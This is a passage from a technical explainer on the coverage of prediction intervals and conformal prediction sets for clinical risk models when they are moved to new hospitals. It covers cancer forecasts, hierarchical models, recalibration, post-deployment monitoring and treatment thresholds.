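Cancer forecasts show the same pattern over time. In *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence*, Møller, Weedon-Fekjær and Haldorsen (2005) used cancer records up to 1987 from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden to predict the number of cases in 1993–97. They made 200 forecasts, one for each combination of 20 cancer types, two sexes and five countries. Their 95% prediction intervals allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters and for random variation in future cases. They also tested each model's fit to past data and dropped the earliest years if the fit was poor.

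Only 104 of the 200 intervals, or 52%, contained the number of cases that occurred. Coverage was worst where the forecasts rested on the most data:

| Cases per year in 1983–87 | Intervals that contained the result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 | 42 of 50 | 84% |
| 71 to 230 | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| 231 to 555 | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| More than 555 | 13 of 50 | 26% |

Coverage was 88% in Iceland (0.3 million people) and 25% in Sweden (8.9 million). Most of the differences between countries disappeared once Møller and colleagues adjusted for the number of cases.

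The forecasts for common cancers may have been no less accurate than those for rarer cancers. According to Møller and colleagues, the forecasting methods then in use typically missed by 10–15% over ten years. For a cancer with 70 cases a year, chance variation alone gives a five-year total a margin of about ±10%, and uncertainty about the trend widens the interval further, so an error of that size often falls within the interval. With 555 cases a year, the margin from chance is only about ±4%. For lung cancer among women, the forecast for Denmark was closer to the truth than the one for Iceland, but only Iceland's interval was wide enough to include the result.

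Møller and colleagues also checked whether they had underestimated the sampling error. Bootstrapping the Danish lung cancer data gave an interval of 32.7 to 36.7 cases per 100,000 women, almost identical to the original 32.6 to 36.8. The original interval had accounted for sampling error correctly, but the actual rate still fell outside it, most likely because the trends up to 1987 did not continue.

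These were forecasts for whole populations. The 200 results are also not independent, since a change in smoking or screening can affect several at once. Still, coverage of 26% among the most common cancers is too low for chance to explain. More data from before 1987 would not have shown what happened afterwards.

### The same models on old and new patients

Recent studies of individual patients mostly test conformal prediction sets rather than intervals for a risk, but they still show how much a result can change outside the source of the development data.

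*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* graded eye damage from photographs, using prediction sets meant to contain the true grade 90% of the time. With one neural network, four methods of building these sets achieved 90.5% to 94.0% coverage on held-out images from the development dataset, but only 65.7% to 76.6% on a second dataset. Another network had similar coverage on the held-out images and lost less on the second dataset, though it also fell below 90%. Coverage on the development dataset therefore gave little indication of which network would do better on the second.

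*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease and found a far larger drop. With the same 90% target, coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the development source and 21% to 25% on intensive care records. Picking one of the two possible diagnoses at random would give 50% coverage, so the models must have been systematically wrong, returned many empty sets, or both. The intensive care records were a demonstration extract that the researchers used as a stress test. The result shows how badly coverage can fail between very different datasets, but it does not show what to expect at a similar hospital.

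Coverage can also hold at a new hospital. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood. They had 936 patients from four studies and left out each study in turn. A logistic regression on 7,660 genes had 56.4% coverage on the omitted studies, against a 90% target. When they summarized the same genes as 50 biological pathways, coverage was 91.0%.

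That success is weak evidence that the predictions were good. The pathway model's AUC was 0.563, barely better than chance. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for everyone. The gene model's Brier score was 0.578, which means it was often confident and wrong. Shukla and colleagues note that pathway models often produced larger sets when uncertain, and a set that contains both death and survival always includes the true outcome. One of the four studies had only 35 patients.

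*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods on pancreatic cancer patients from outside the development data. The methods reached only 78% to 85% coverage when the target was 95%, but all exceeded 80% when that was the target. The prediction sets nearly always named a single subtype, so their coverage was close to the classifier's accuracy. An accuracy of about 85% is enough to meet the 80% target without any adjustment for the new patients, so meeting it is not evidence that the methods had adapted to them.

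Combined coverage across several new hospitals can also look better than coverage at any one of them. If a 90% method covers 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined coverage is 90%. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, studied this problem with 106,488 intensive care records from 82 US hospitals. Hospitals recorded different measurements, so the researchers compared coverage between patients with and without a particular measurement. When they calibrated on all patients together and tested on other hospitals, coverage for the group further from the 90% target was off by 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points on average. In a second dataset, they moved models between care units of a single hospital, and coverage for that group was off by 5.8 to 8.3 points.

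The first test combined about 16 hospitals at a time, so errors in opposite directions could cancel, while the second tested one unit at a time. The results therefore don't show that units within one hospital differ more than hospitals do. To avoid this cancellation, a developer who reports external coverage should give a figure for each hospital.

### Uncertainty that old patients cannot reduce

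In the calculation with $\tau=0.3$, data from the old hospitals could show how much hospitals differ, but not where the new hospital falls among them. Robin Young proves a more general result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using an example with two regions of data. In clinical terms, suppose that every development patient belongs to group A, where half of patients die, and the next patient belongs to group B, where either everyone dies or everyone survives. The model assigns equal probability to the two possibilities for group B.

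Each outcome in group A has a 50% probability whichever possibility is true, so these outcomes provide no information about group B. The predicted risk for the new patient is still 0.5 after 500 patients from group A or five million. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because anyone who knew which possibility was true could predict the new patient's outcome with certainty. The mutual information stays at its maximum of 0.693 nats, though a single outcome from group B would reduce it to zero.

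Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. By Young's theorem, no classification can match both the definition and the measure in every case. In this example, all the uncertainty is epistemic according to the measure, but none of it is according to the definition, because more data of the same kind would remove none of it. Young resolves this by putting uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove in a separate category.

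The result also holds when neither death nor survival is certain. If the risk in group B is either 0.1 or 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, however many group A patients the developer adds. Ten outcomes from group B would bring its expected value below 0.01 nats. If the development population included a few group B patients, adding data from it would eventually reduce the uncertainty, but if they made up one in 10,000, a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including any. In another of Young's examples, extra data from the original population increased the epistemic uncertainty from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, because the data made two rival versions of the model differ more in their predictions for the new case without showing which version was right.

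Differences between real hospitals are less extreme, so one patient would not reveal them. With $\tau=0.3$ and a risk of about 0.3, halving the variance in the new hospital's log-odds would require outcomes from roughly 53 of its own patients, and no amount of data from the old hospitals could replace them.

### Why an ensemble may agree and still be wrong

Many developers estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several neural networks and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young tested this method with sets of eight small networks in the example where the risk in group B is either 0.1 or 0.9, training them on many simulated worlds of both kinds. The networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout.

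The networks agreed because each had independently learned the best single forecast, which is 0.5 when nobody knows whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.9. To represent that uncertainty correctly, half of them would have had to predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, but standard training penalizes both forecasts.

Most clinical networks learn from one real dataset instead of many simulated ones, which creates a different problem. If the data do not determine the prediction for an unfamiliar patient, the networks may disagree because they started from different random values. For a simple linear model, Young shows that doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance between the models' predictions. The disagreement can therefore be too large or too small depending on that spread, which is unrelated to the patients. Held-out patients from group A would not expose either problem, because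 the model is right about group A.

### Tests on unfamiliar patients

These results show that uncertainty estimates sometimes fail to rise. A logistic model's credible interval usually does widen for a patient whose recorded characteristics are far from average, because errors in the coefficients then have a larger effect. But it cannot widen in response to a difference that is not recorded, such as better nursing care.

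A neural network's estimated uncertainty does not always rise when the data change. *Deep learning for dose-averaged linear energy transfer estimation* tested networks that predict how proton radiotherapy deposits energy in the body. A network trained on one method of delivering the beam was more uncertain about patients treated with another. The researchers had no reference values for one hospital, so they used the predicted uncertainty to estimate the network's accuracy there and could not verify the estimate. By contrast, the review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which researchers hid half of the time points in patient records. Forecast errors rose sharply, but the estimated uncertainty fell. That study used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its predictions change.

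*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that epistemic uncertainty can warn of a change in patient population. Its 90% intervals for five-year forecasts of three measures of the disease covered 89% to 97% of held-out results from the development programme. Five networks were then applied to 300 people from another study, where epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high, while aleatoric uncertainty changed by less than 10%. The 30% of records with the highest epistemic uncertainty also contained about 61% of the misclassified diagnoses.

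The true difference between the two groups may have been larger than it appeared. The second study lacked six of the cognitive scores that the networks used, so Hariharan and colleagues filled them in with averages from the development data. This made the new patients look more like the development patients than they really were.

Such a warning is more useful for choosing which patients to review than for restoring coverage. For a dementia severity score, the epistemic standard deviation in the development programme was 0.275 and the aleatoric standard deviation was 0.913. Raising these by 34% and 6% respectively, the increases Hariharan and colleagues found, would widen an interval by only about 9%. If forecast errors grew by 50%, the widened 95% interval would cover about 85% of results.

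## Testing and correcting intervals at new hospitals

A rise in estimated uncertainty can indicate that patients differ from those used to build the model, but developers need the patients' outcomes to determine how many intervals are wrong. To estimate coverage at a new hospital, a developer needs outcomes from hospitals whose data were not used to build the model.

### Leaving out whole hospitals

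Random folds do not test how a model's intervals perform at new hospitals. Suppose 500 patients come from ten hospitals, with 50 from each. If the developer assigns them to five folds at random, every hospital contributes about 40 patients to each training set and ten to each test fold. The developer can instead leave out all 50 patients from one hospital, fit the model to the other 450, test it on those 50, and repeat this for each hospital. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation and recommend it for examining how performance varies between hospitals. The final model still uses all 500 patients.

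Coverage can differ between random folds and folds that leave out whole hospitals. On the rehabilitation ward, stays vary around a patient's expected stay with a standard deviation of 3 days. Suppose that the average stay for similar patients also varies between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 2 days. If the model estimates an adjustment for each hospital, intervals of ±5.9 days contain about 95% of stays in random folds. The model has no adjustment for a hospital left out entirely, so the same intervals contain about 90% of stays on average across such hospitals, and only 74% at a hospital where patients stay 4 days longer than average.

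This problem affects a model without hospital adjustments less, because its errors in random folds already include the differences between hospitals. But other predictors, such as coding habits or the type of scanner, can identify the hospital indirectly. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues did not split their folds by hospital, so their study of hospital stays can't show how well their calibration works at hospitals outside the data.

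### Known and new hospitals in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model describes the variation between patients and the variation between hospitals together. For patient $i$ at hospital $j$, the length of stay is

$$y_{ij}=x_{ij}^{T}\beta+\alpha_j+\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \alpha_j\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The hospital effect $\alpha_j$ is the number of extra days that patients stay there, compared with similar patients at an average hospital. For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect shifts the log-odds instead:

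$$\ln\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}}=x_{ij}^{T}\beta+\alpha_j$$

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes between predicting another outcome in a group already observed and predicting one in a new group. For a known hospital, earlier patients provide evidence about $\alpha_j$. If $m$ of them stayed $d$ days longer than predicted on average, and the other parameters are known, the posterior for the effect is

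$$\alpha_j\mid D\sim N\!\left(\frac{m\tau^2}{m\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,d,\; v_j\right),\qquad v_j=\frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{m\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau=2$, $\sigma=3$ and five patients who stayed 3 days longer than predicted, the estimated effect is 0.69 × 3, or 2.1 days. The estimate is less than 3 days because the five long stays could be partly due to chance.

A new hospital has no earlier patients, so its effect has to come from the between-hospital distribution, $N(0,\tau^2)$. If $\mu$ is the predicted stay at an average hospital and $\hat\alpha_j$ is the estimated effect, the 95% intervals are

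$$\text{known hospital: }\mu+\hat\alpha_j\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+v_j}\qquad\qquad\text{new hospital: }\mu\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

An interval for a risk leaves out $\sigma^2$ because the risk describes a group of similar patients. If the posterior standard deviation of the log-odds at an average hospital is $s$, the 95% interval at a new hospital extends $1.96\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$ on either side of its center, on the log-odds scale.

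With MCMC, the developer samples a new hospital effect for each posterior draw, using that draw's value of $\tau$, and calculates the patient's risk. Setting the effect to zero gives the interval for an average hospital, which can exclude the patient's risk in most new hospitals.

The next table shows how the intervals narrow as a hospital accumulates patients. The risk column assumes a risk of 0.30 at an average hospital, $s=0.1$, $\tau=0.3$, and local patients with similar risks whose outcomes match the predictions.

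| Earlier patients from the hospital | 95% interval for a patient's stay | 95% credible interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±7.1 days | 0.19–0.44 |
| 5 | ±6.3 days | 0.19–0.44 |
| 50 | ±5.9 days | 0.22–0.40 |
| 500 | ±5.9 days | 0.26–0.34 |

Data from five patients removes most of the extra width from the interval for length of stay but hardly changes the interval for the risk. Each yes-or-no outcome carries little information, so it takes many to detect a modest hospital effect.

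The ±7.1-day interval has 95% coverage averaged over new hospitals. It would contain 98% of stays at an average hospital and 85% at one where patients stay 4 days longer. Its width depends on $\tau$, which is hard to estimate from a few hospitals. Even if the developer knew the effects of ten hospitals exactly, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau$ would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with about 0.8 to 1.2 times for 50 hospitals.

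### Hospitals as the sample size

Suppose a developer calculates a 95% interval for the average stay at each of ten new hospitals, and all ten intervals contain the actual average. If true coverage were $c$, the probability of this result would be $c^{10}$. That is about 5% when $c$ is 0.74, so the result is compatible with true coverage as low as 74%. With 10,000 patients at each hospital instead of 100, the developer could measure the averages more precisely, but would still have only ten hospitals for estimating coverage.

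| New hospitals, all hits | 95% lower bound for true coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the developer needs 59 hits in 59, or 92 in 93 if there is one miss. A method with exactly 95% coverage would produce 59 straight hits only about 5% of the time, so a more realistic aim is to rule out serious failures. For example, 19 hits in 19 are enough to show with the same confidence that coverage is at least 85%.

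These calculations assume that the hospitals are a random sample of those where the model will be used. Hospitals that share data for research may differ from the rest.

In their intensive care study, You and colleagues assigned each hospital one of four roles: fitting the model, choosing the patient groups, setting the thresholds or testing. They repeated the process with different assignments, but point out that the repeats are not independent replications because they share hospitals.

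### How 469 models varied between settings

The largest study of how much models vary between settings concerns the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular disease models. The median was two validations per model, but about half the models had only one, and 15% had five or more.

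For each model, van Leeuwen and colleagues separated sampling error from real differences between settings. The standard deviation of a model's true AUC between settings, $\tau$, was about 0.055 on average. If $s$ is the standard error of the model's average AUC, the 95% prediction interval for a new setting is

$$\text{average AUC}\pm1.96\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$$

More validations reduce $s$ but not $\tau$. The following figures assume that $\tau$ is 0.05 and each validation has a standard error of 0.025:

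| Validations | Margin for the average AUC | Margin for the AUC in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.11 | ±0.15 |
| 2 | ±0.08 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | ±0.03 | ±0.10 |
| 83 | ±0.01 | ±0.10 |

The last row matches the number of validations of EuroSCORE, a model for heart surgery patients. The published version of the study, *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), explains that a model with an average AUC of 0.7 could have an AUC anywhere from 0.6 (poor) to 0.8 (good).

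A single validation can be misleading. The first validation of CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina, gave an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After nine validations, the average AUC was 0.69, and the prediction interval for a new setting was 0.50 to 0.89.

Standard methods often miss this variation because they have to set $\tau$ to zero with a single validation and often estimate it as zero with a few. When van Leeuwen and colleagues tested prediction intervals on validations they had left out, standard intervals based on one study had severe undercoverage. Intervals that used the typical $\tau$ from the whole registry had close to 95% coverage, even after one study. A developer with few hospitals could use the same approach and base the prior for $\tau$ on similar models.

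Differences in patient mix explain some of this variation. In an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, the AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in clinical trial data, and about half of the fall occurred because the trial patients were more alike. The 469-model study did not measure how calibration varies, so it cannot provide a value of $\tau$ for credible intervals.

A review of sepsis models, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, found an even wider range. Across 34 reports, the average AUC was 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933), but the prediction interval for a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983. The reports covered many models and definitions of sepsis, so differences between hospitals explain only part of this range.

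### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to set the width of an interval. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, the developer fits the model to one set of patients and measures its errors on $n$ others, the calibration set. The half-width of every new interval is the error in position $0.95(n+1)$, the same rule that can set a separate width for each group of patients. With 99 calibration patients, that is the 95th smallest error. If a new patient is exchangeable with those 99, the new error is among the 95 smallest of the 100 with a probability of 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if no two errors are equal, coverage satisfies

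$$0.95\le P\{Y_{\text{new}}\in C(X_{\text{new}})\}\le0.95+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The prediction set includes every outcome whose error would be no larger than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.3 gets a set with both death and survival, while one with a predicted risk of 0.1 gets survival alone. The guarantee is about the outcome, so it does not apply to an interval for Sam's risk.

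The guarantee is again an average over possible calibration sets. For independent patients from one population, coverage varies between sets of 99 patients with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and has about a one in 40 chance of being below 90%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee because a hospital uses only the calibration set it drew. A more cautious developer can use the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th, which gives at least a 95% chance that the intervals will cover 95% or more of future patients.

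At a new hospital, where exchangeability may fail, the available corrections depend on what the developer knows about its patients.

### Weighting for a different patient mix

If only the patient mix differs, the developer can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the new hospital. The weight of a patient with characteristics $x$ is proportional to

$$r(x)=\frac{\text{frequency of }x\text{ at the new hospital}}{\text{frequency of }x\text{ in the calibration set's population}}$$

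In the earlier example, 10% of patients had complications, and intervals of ±6.5 days covered 95% of stays. At a hospital where half of patients have complications, coverage fell to 87%. To match this mix, each calibration patient with complications should have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each routine patient a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted 95th percentile of the errors is about 9.0 days, so intervals of about ±9.0 days restore 95% coverage at the new hospital. Coverage is still uneven, at 99.7% for routine patients and 90% for those with complications.

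This method requires the characteristics of patients at the new hospital but not their outcomes, so the developer can use it before the model goes into service. The weighting reduces precision, because 1,000 calibration patients with these weights provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The method also includes the new patient's own weight and treats that patient's error as infinite. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, the interval is infinitely long. This would happen for a patient with complications if the calibration set had only 90 patients.

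The method fails if some kinds of patient at the new hospital are missing from the old data, because no weight can make up for them. It also fails if patients with the same characteristics tend to have different outcomes at the two hospitals. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for diagnosis when only the disease rate has changed, with weights based on the outcome. If half of the calibration patients had the disease but only a fifth of new patients do, patients with the disease get a weight of 0.4 and the others 1.6. The developer needs to know the new disease rate, and patients with the disease must show the same symptoms as before. If both the patient mix and the relation between characteristics and outcomes have changed, the weights depend on a joint distribution that the developer seldom knows.

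### Group-aware calibration

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration on patients pooled from several hospitals is valid only for that mixture of hospitals. Suppose half of the patients come from a hospital where errors have a standard deviation of 3 days and half from one where it is 5 days. Pooled intervals of ±8.4 days cover 95% of patients overall, but 99.5% at the first hospital and 91% at the second. A single width with at least 95% coverage at both would have to be ±9.8 days, which covers 99.9% at the first. Calibrating each hospital separately would allow ±5.9 and ±9.8 days, but it requires at least 19 patients with known outcomes from each hospital.

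The same idea can protect yes-or-no predictions against a change in the outcome rate. Suppose prediction sets include the true outcome for 99% of survivors but only 59% of patients who die. When 10% of patients die, overall coverage is 95%, but at a hospital where 20% die, it is 91%. A developer can prevent this by setting one threshold from the errors of patients who died and another from the errors of those who survived. If both groups have 95% coverage, any mixture of them does too, provided that patients with the same outcome are alike at both hospitals. But with fewer than 19 deaths in the calibration set, every prediction set has to include death.

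If a new hospital has no outcome data, its intervals can be calibrated using other hospitals as the units. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extended conformal prediction to data in which whole groups are exchangeable. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) describes a version that fits the model at some hospitals and measures its errors at others. This version gives each of the $K$ calibration hospitals a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, split equally among its patients, and assigns the remaining $1/(K+1)$ to an infinite error that represents the new hospital. A 95% interval is finite only if this remaining weight is at most 5%, which requires at least 19 calibration hospitals, however many patients each has.

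This guarantees 95% coverage for a patient at a randomly chosen new hospital, but coverage at a particular hospital can be lower. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* also considers a stricter goal, which limits both the share of outcomes that the intervals miss within a hospital and the share of hospitals where misses exceed that limit. On the rehabilitation wards, with $\tau=2$ and $\sigma=3$, intervals of ±7.1 days cover 95% of stays on average. Covering at least 95% of stays at 95% of hospitals would require intervals of ±8.9 days. Once a new hospital has a few outcomes, the developer can use those as well, as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) discusses.

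### Recalibration on local patients

The most direct correction is to repeat the calibration with patients from the new hospital. The developer keeps the model, measures its errors on local patients and uses those errors to set a new interval width. As long as the hospital does not change, its future patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, so the conformal guarantee applies again.

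Correcting only the width can make intervals wider than necessary. At a hospital where patients stay an average of 6 days longer than predicted, the developer would have to widen the intervals from ±5.9 to ±10.9 days to restore 95% coverage. Adding 6 days to every prediction would restore coverage at the original width. The developer should therefore correct the predictions first, then set the width using a different group of local patients.

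For a yes-or-no outcome, developers often recalibrate the risks with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\text{logit}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\text{logit}(\pi)$ is the log-odds. The intercept $a$ moves all the risks up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads them out or brings them together. Applying the line to both ends of a credible interval moves the interval but does not account for uncertainty about $a$ and $b$.

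That uncertainty can be large. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, give the standard error for the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected events. With $N$ patients and an event rate of $\phi$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\phi}{N\phi}}$$

If 7% of patients die, a sample of 500 local patients will include about 35 deaths, and the 95% interval for the ratio will run from 27% below the estimate to 38% above it. Narrowing the margin to about 10% would take about 5,600 patients. Because planners do not know in advance how well the model will perform, the researchers propose simulating many plausible validation studies and choosing a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision.

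A hierarchical model can work with fewer local patients because it also uses the distribution of effects at other hospitals. But it pulls an unusual hospital's estimates towards the average, and a very unusual one may need many patients to overcome this.

### Direct transfer and local recalibration in cancer survival

Hong compared the original calibration with a local one in the 2026 study of survival predictions from microscope images. The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US collection of tumour samples, and covered two kinds of kidney cancer and cancers of the lung, stomach and endometrium. Hong tested 18 network designs in five folds for each of the five cancers, training 450 models in total. The data did not record which hospital each patient came from, so Hong could not leave out whole hospitals.

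Each model gave a lower bound on survival time that a patient should exceed with 90% probability. In the original data, estimated coverage was close to the target for clear-cell kidney cancer (91.3%), lung cancer (92.2%) and stomach cancer (93.3%). It was 98.5% for papillary kidney cancer and 98.2% for endometrial cancer, where follow-up ended before death for most patients.

Hong then applied five of the designs, without retraining, to three cohorts from another collection. In direct transfer, the bounds kept their original calibration. In local recalibration, some of the new patients set the bounds and others tested them. The table gives results for the method that allows for incomplete follow-up, where coverage should again be 90%:

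| External cohort | Patients | Direct transfer: coverage | Typical bound | Local recalibration: coverage | Typical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 198 | 96.0% | 330 days | 95.4% | 322 days |
| Lung cancer | 199 | 100.2% | 54 days | 101.2% | 120 days |
| Endometrial cancer | 93 | 100.9% | 226 days | 101.4% | 275 days |

Four of the estimates exceed 100% because of the correction for incomplete follow-up. In the endometrial group, only ten of the 93 patients died. If the 90% bounds were exactly right, about nine patients would die before reaching their bounds, so almost every recorded death would have to occur before the patient's bound. Hong treats these results as illustrative.

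All six coverage estimates were above the target, so direct transfer did not cause undercoverage in any of the three groups. Local recalibration moved only the kidney estimate closer to the target, by 0.6 points. For lung cancer, recalibration made the bounds more useful by more than doubling the typical bound without lowering estimated coverage, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that either set of bounds had the right coverage.

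Coverage above the target is also a failure. A lower bound of zero days on survival time has 100% coverage but is useless to a patient. Suppose patients die at a constant rate and 10% die within 300 days. A correct 90% bound is 300 days, but a bound with 96% coverage is 116 days. In direct transfer, the simpler method that treats the end of follow-up as a death had an estimated 98.7% coverage for lung cancer, with a typical bound of six days.

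Hong also tried a group-aware version on the original cancers, dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk. The target was still 90%. The table gives average numbers in the test groups:

| Cancer | Low risk: patients (deaths) | Coverage | High risk: patients (deaths) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, clear-cell | 17.5 (3.0) | 28% | 17.4 (9.8) | 80% |
| Kidney, papillary | 9.0 (0.7) | 25% | 9.3 (2.4) | 57% |
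| Lung | 15.3 (3.7) | 36% | 16.0 (7.7) | 76% |
| Stomach | 12.3 (4.0) | 38% | 12.4 (5.5) | 78% |
| Endometrial | 17.0 (1.5) | 34% | 16.8 (4.1) | 65% |

Hong concludes that the bounds' coverage was too low in every group, but these estimates probably exaggerate the shortfall. In the low-risk papillary kidney group, only about 7% of patients died during follow-up, so the data cannot directly show that 75% died before their bounds. For these groups, Hong divided the weighted hits by the total weight instead of the number of patients. The weights were nearly equal, so they cancel out, which removes the correction for incomplete follow-up. In the earlier example with 100 patients, this formula would give 80% instead of 90.9%.

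The group-aware version fell short in a separate test of one network design that used the original formula, with overall coverage of 72% for clear-cell kidney cancer and 79% for lung cancer. Dividing the survival curve into 16 periods instead of four raised these figures to 90% and 89%, but coverage in the worst groups was only 74% and 77%. Calibrating each group separately was unreliable because each had only a handful of deaths.

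### Monitoring after deployment

Local recalibration reflects a hospital at one point in time, so Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's performance after deployment. For length-of-stay intervals, a hospital could count how many stays fall outside their intervals in each successive group of 100 patients, and investigate if there are 11 or more. If coverage has fallen to 85%, about 90% of groups will trigger an investigation. If coverage is still 95%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% per group, and about 13% for at least one in 12 groups.

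The hospital must wait for outcomes before counting them, and some become known sooner than others. Suppose 1,000 patients join evenly over a year, each with a 10% risk of dying within 12 months of joining, and that deaths are spread evenly over those 12 months. Six months after the last patient joins, the hospital knows of about 88 deaths but only 450 patients who have survived their full 12 months. The death rate among these 538 patients is 16%, which makes a correct model look much too optimistic. The hospital should count only the 500 patients who joined at least 12 months ago, of whom about 50 died, or use a method that allows for incomplete follow-up. Recent data instead understate length of stay, because short stays end first and the longest ones are missing.

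Monitoring a ten-year risk model would be almost useless if the hospital waited for complete outcomes. The hospital can check the patient mix and measurements immediately and, if the model makes one-year predictions, compare them with deaths in the first year. Neither check can confirm the ten-year intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe giving more weight to the patients considered most relevant, such as recent ones, when nobody knows how the population has changed. This can bring coverage closer to the target but does not guarantee it.

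Recalibration can also mislead when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital gives the drug from the earlier example, which lowers a risk of 0.30 to 0.18, to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.20. Predictions of 0.30 were correct under usual care but now look too high. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, similar patients will have a predicted risk of 0.18, so they will not receive the drug and their actual risk will be 0.30. More data from treated patients would narrow the credible interval around 0.18, but the interval would still be wrong for untreated patients.

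To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received the drug and state whether each prediction assumes treatment. Patients with predicted risks below 0.20 still receive usual care, so their outcomes can provide a fair check at low risks, but not at the risks where the model changes treatment. If several hospitals introduce the model at different times, those still waiting can provide outcomes for higher-risk patients under usual care, but the comparison has to allow for differences between the hospitals.

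## What the intervals are used for in clinical decisions

If a doctor can choose only whether to treat a patient, the best choice depends on the mean of the patient's risk distribution, not its width. The width matters when the doctor has other options, such as asking a specialist or collecting more data.

### Why the mean decides

Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and $H$ the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient with risk $\pi$, the expected gain from treatment is

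$$G(\pi)=\pi B-(1-\pi)H$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$, so averaging the gain over the posterior gives the same answer as inserting the posterior mean:

$$E[G(\pi)]=E[\pi]\,B-(1-E[\pi])\,H$$

Treatment is the better choice when this is positive, which happens when

$$E[\pi]>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. A threshold of 0.05 implies that the benefit is 19 times the harm. Sadatsafavi and Riley use this argument, which they take from Pauker and Kassirer, to justify reporting the posterior mean.

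With $H=1$ and $B=19$, a patient whose risk is known to be 0.06 gains 0.06 × 19 − 0.94 = 0.20 from treatment. Another patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10. Treatment loses 0.60 if the risk is 0.02 and gains 1.00 if it is 0.10, so the average gain is also 0.20.

Treatment can be the better choice even when most of a patient's risk distribution lies below the treatment threshold. About 58% of Sam's posterior distribution lies below 0.04, the threshold that Sadatsafavi and Riley consider plausible, but its mean is 0.042. A doctor using that threshold should treat Sam, because the benefit if the risk is high outweighs the loss if it is low.

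*Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) lists as an open question whether uncertainty about a risk can change the best decision, perhaps when the losses are asymmetric. Asymmetric losses alone cannot make uncertainty matter, because they only move the decision threshold. Uncertainty can change the decision only if the gain is not linear in the risk, for instance because a patient would accept a worse average result to avoid not knowing the risk.

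### The prostate biopsy example

A rule that compares the mean risk with a threshold does not use the interval's width directly, but accounting for uncertainty can change the mean. Riley and colleagues describe a patient who would choose a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic equation gives a plug-in risk of 0.051, which is above the threshold, but the mean of the patient's uncertainty distribution is 0.047, so using the mean changes the decision to no biopsy.

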